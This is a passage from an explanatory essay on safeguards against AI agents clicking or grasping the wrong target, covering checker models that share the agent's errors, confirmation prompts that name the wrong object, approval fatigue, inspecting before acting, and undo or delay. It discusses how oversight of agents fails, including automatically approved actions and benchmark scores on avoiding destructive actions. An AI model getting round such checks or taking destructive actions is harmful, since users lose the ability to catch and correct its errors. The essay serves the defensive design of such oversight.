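Abstention of this kind works better for hallucinated targets than for misbound ones. A Dispute button for invoice B exists, so e should be high. The circle is on a Dispute button, so v may be high too. On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen, the enlarged area would be 512 pixels wide and start at x = 744. It would show all four buttons but cut off a status column farther to the left, so the checker might not see that the row is marked "Paid".

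The full method, which also zooms in and compares alternative clicks, raised the smaller model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 51.3% to 66.2%, but increased the average time per instruction from 4.7 to 24.9 seconds. On a different test, the larger model's accuracy on instructions that identify a target by its relation to other elements rose from 22.6% to 38.4%. The invoice task uses this kind of instruction, so an agent would still need another safeguard.

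### Robots that refuse

*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) adds a selection step before a robot policy. A vision-language model receives an image of the scene with each object numbered and picks the numbers of the objects that fit the instruction. The system then hides everything else and gives the policy only the shapes of the selected objects.

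To test refusal, the researchers put one object on a table and asked for a different one. With the selection step, the robot left the object alone in about 95% of trials. π0.5 did so in about 40%, and three other policies in 10% to 15%. The training demonstrations always showed the robot picking up the only object on the table, so these policies had no examples of refusing.

Refusal doesn't help when the requested object is present but the model selects another. If the model mistakenly associates the blue cap with the bottle of cleaning fluid, the system hides the water bottle and leaves only the cleaning fluid visible to the arm. With three objects in a row and instructions such as "place the left object in the bin", the robot succeeded about 75% of the time. The system makes its main selection once, at the start, so a mistake can persist for the whole run.

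Selection leaves a record of the chosen object, which a person or another program could check before the arm moves. The optimised system made a run with the policy π0 about 13% longer.

### Why a checker with the same eyes is weak

If the agent and its checker misread a screen the same way, the checker approves the error. For example, when AdaGround's two ways of zooming led to different clicks, the smaller model scored both. In 28.5% of 1,066 such comparisons, the scores were equal to four decimal places, usually because the model was fully confident in both clicks. In 56 of these ties, exactly one click was right, and the method chose it 28 times, no better than chance.

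The checker was still useful overall. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it chose correctly in 177 of the 227 comparisons where exactly one click was right. But Wang and colleagues warn that a preference for a plausible wrong element affects every decision the checker controls.

A checker is less useful when it tends to make the same errors as the agent. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent makes 10,000 clicks, 100 of them wrong. A checker that misses 10% of errors at random would let about 10 wrong clicks through. If the checker instead tends to misread the same look-alikes as the agent and misses 60% of the agent's errors, about 60 would get through.

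| Checker | Wrong clicks approved by one checker | Wrong clicks approved by two such checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% at random | 10 | 1 |
| Misses 60% of the agent's errors | 60 | 36 if the second errs independently, 60 if it makes the same mistakes |

Under the assumptions of the earlier risk calculation, the first checker would reduce the chance of damage per task from 1% to 0.1%, and the second only to 0.6%.

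Both checkers could get the same score on a general test. Suppose the test has 1,000 wrong clicks: 900 obvious mistakes and 100 look-alikes. If the second checker misses 40 of the obvious mistakes and 60 of the look-alikes, it misses 10% overall, but it would miss 60% of the errors from an agent that makes only look-alike errors. Developers should therefore test a checker on errors from the agent it will supervise.

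Having a different model check the action may help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of other models' work. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. But *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites evidence that panels of model judges share errors because of their training. Neither result comes from tasks on screens, where different models often choose the same distractor.

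Using different evidence for the check is probably safer than only using a different model. A program could look up the button's row in the page's list of controls. If there is no list, the checker could read the marked row without being told which invoice the agent wants, and the program could compare the answer with the intended target. This makes the agent's description less likely to influence the reading, though the checker could still misread the row on its own.

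### Inspecting before committing

An agent can also gather new evidence before it acts. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on a general theory of agents, recommend low-effort exploratory actions before consequential ones, but they didn't measure the effect. Hovering over an icon may reveal its name and expose a misread symbol. Hovering would help less with two identical buttons, because both would show "Dispute". Opening the invoice's details would be more useful, since that page could show the invoice's number and status.

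The agent also has to act on what it finds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one example from *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), an agent trying to set double line spacing repeatedly chose neighbouring buttons. A better procedure would have the agent copy the invoice number from the details page and have a program block the dispute unless that number matches the target.

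### Asking the user to confirm

Developers rely heavily on confirmation. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* described confirmation prompts before critical actions. Google currently requires the developer's program to ask the user before carrying out an action that the model has marked as risky. Anthropic tells developers to have a person confirm decisions with real consequences, such as financial transactions. Its guidance for users warns that "Claude makes mistakes, and no safeguards are perfect". The guidance also explains that Claude asks permission before it accesses a new application, but that permission covers both invoices, so it can't catch this error.

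OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers confirmations during computer use and accidental destruction of data. According to a summary by Tabbit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on high-risk communications and 0.93 on general confirmations. On avoiding destructive actions, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The confirmation scores appear to measure whether the model asks when it should, which a model could do perfectly while still naming the wrong object in its request.

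The wording of the request therefore matters. The table compares a request based on what the agent believes with one based on where its click would land.

| Misbinding | Request based on the agent's belief | Request based on the click |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the places in "below" and selects A | "Dispute invoice A?" | "Dispute invoice A, status Paid?" |
| Selects B but assigns A's buttons to it | "Dispute invoice B?" | "Dispute invoice A, status Paid?" |
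| Attaches "Dispute" to B's left-hand button | "Dispute invoice B?" | "Pay invoice B, status Due?" |

In the last two rows of the table, a careful user would approve the request based on the agent's belief and get the wrong action. The request based on the click exposes all three errors. To write it, the program can use the click's coordinates to find the control in the page's list of controls, then copy the text of that control's row. If there is no list, it can show the user the row with the click marked. Asking the agent to describe its own click would put the mistaken belief back into the request.

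The program must also carry out exactly what the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work showing that the approved and executed actions can differ. Suppose the user approves a click on B's Dispute button at (1000, 360), but a new invoice then appears at the top and pushes every row down by 60 pixels. A click at the approved coordinates would now hit A's Dispute button. The program should check the target again just before it clicks.

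*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that asks for approval more often can be less safe, because a tired reviewer starts to approve everything. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information for the user to judge it, with some reports involving both problems.

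*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that often the only alternative that commercial agents offer is an automatic reviewer based on a language model, which may share the agent's errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. On the invoice page, the agent would then ask for confirmation once, just before the dispute, instead of before every click.

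### Undo and delay

Undo and delay can reduce the damage from a wrong click, though they don't prevent it. A program can rely on recycle bins and backups, and it can also hold a payment or message for ten minutes. Someone still has to notice the mistake in time. The message "Your dispute will be sent in ten minutes" gives the user little reason to look, while "Invoice A, status Paid, will be disputed in ten minutes" reveals the error.

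Leaving the correction to the agent is risky. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through text commands. They almost always checked their work, but many errors remained, and the agents repaired only about half of those they detected.

The best time for a robot to check is often after it grasps the bottle, when it can hold the bottle up to a camera and look at the cap before pouring.
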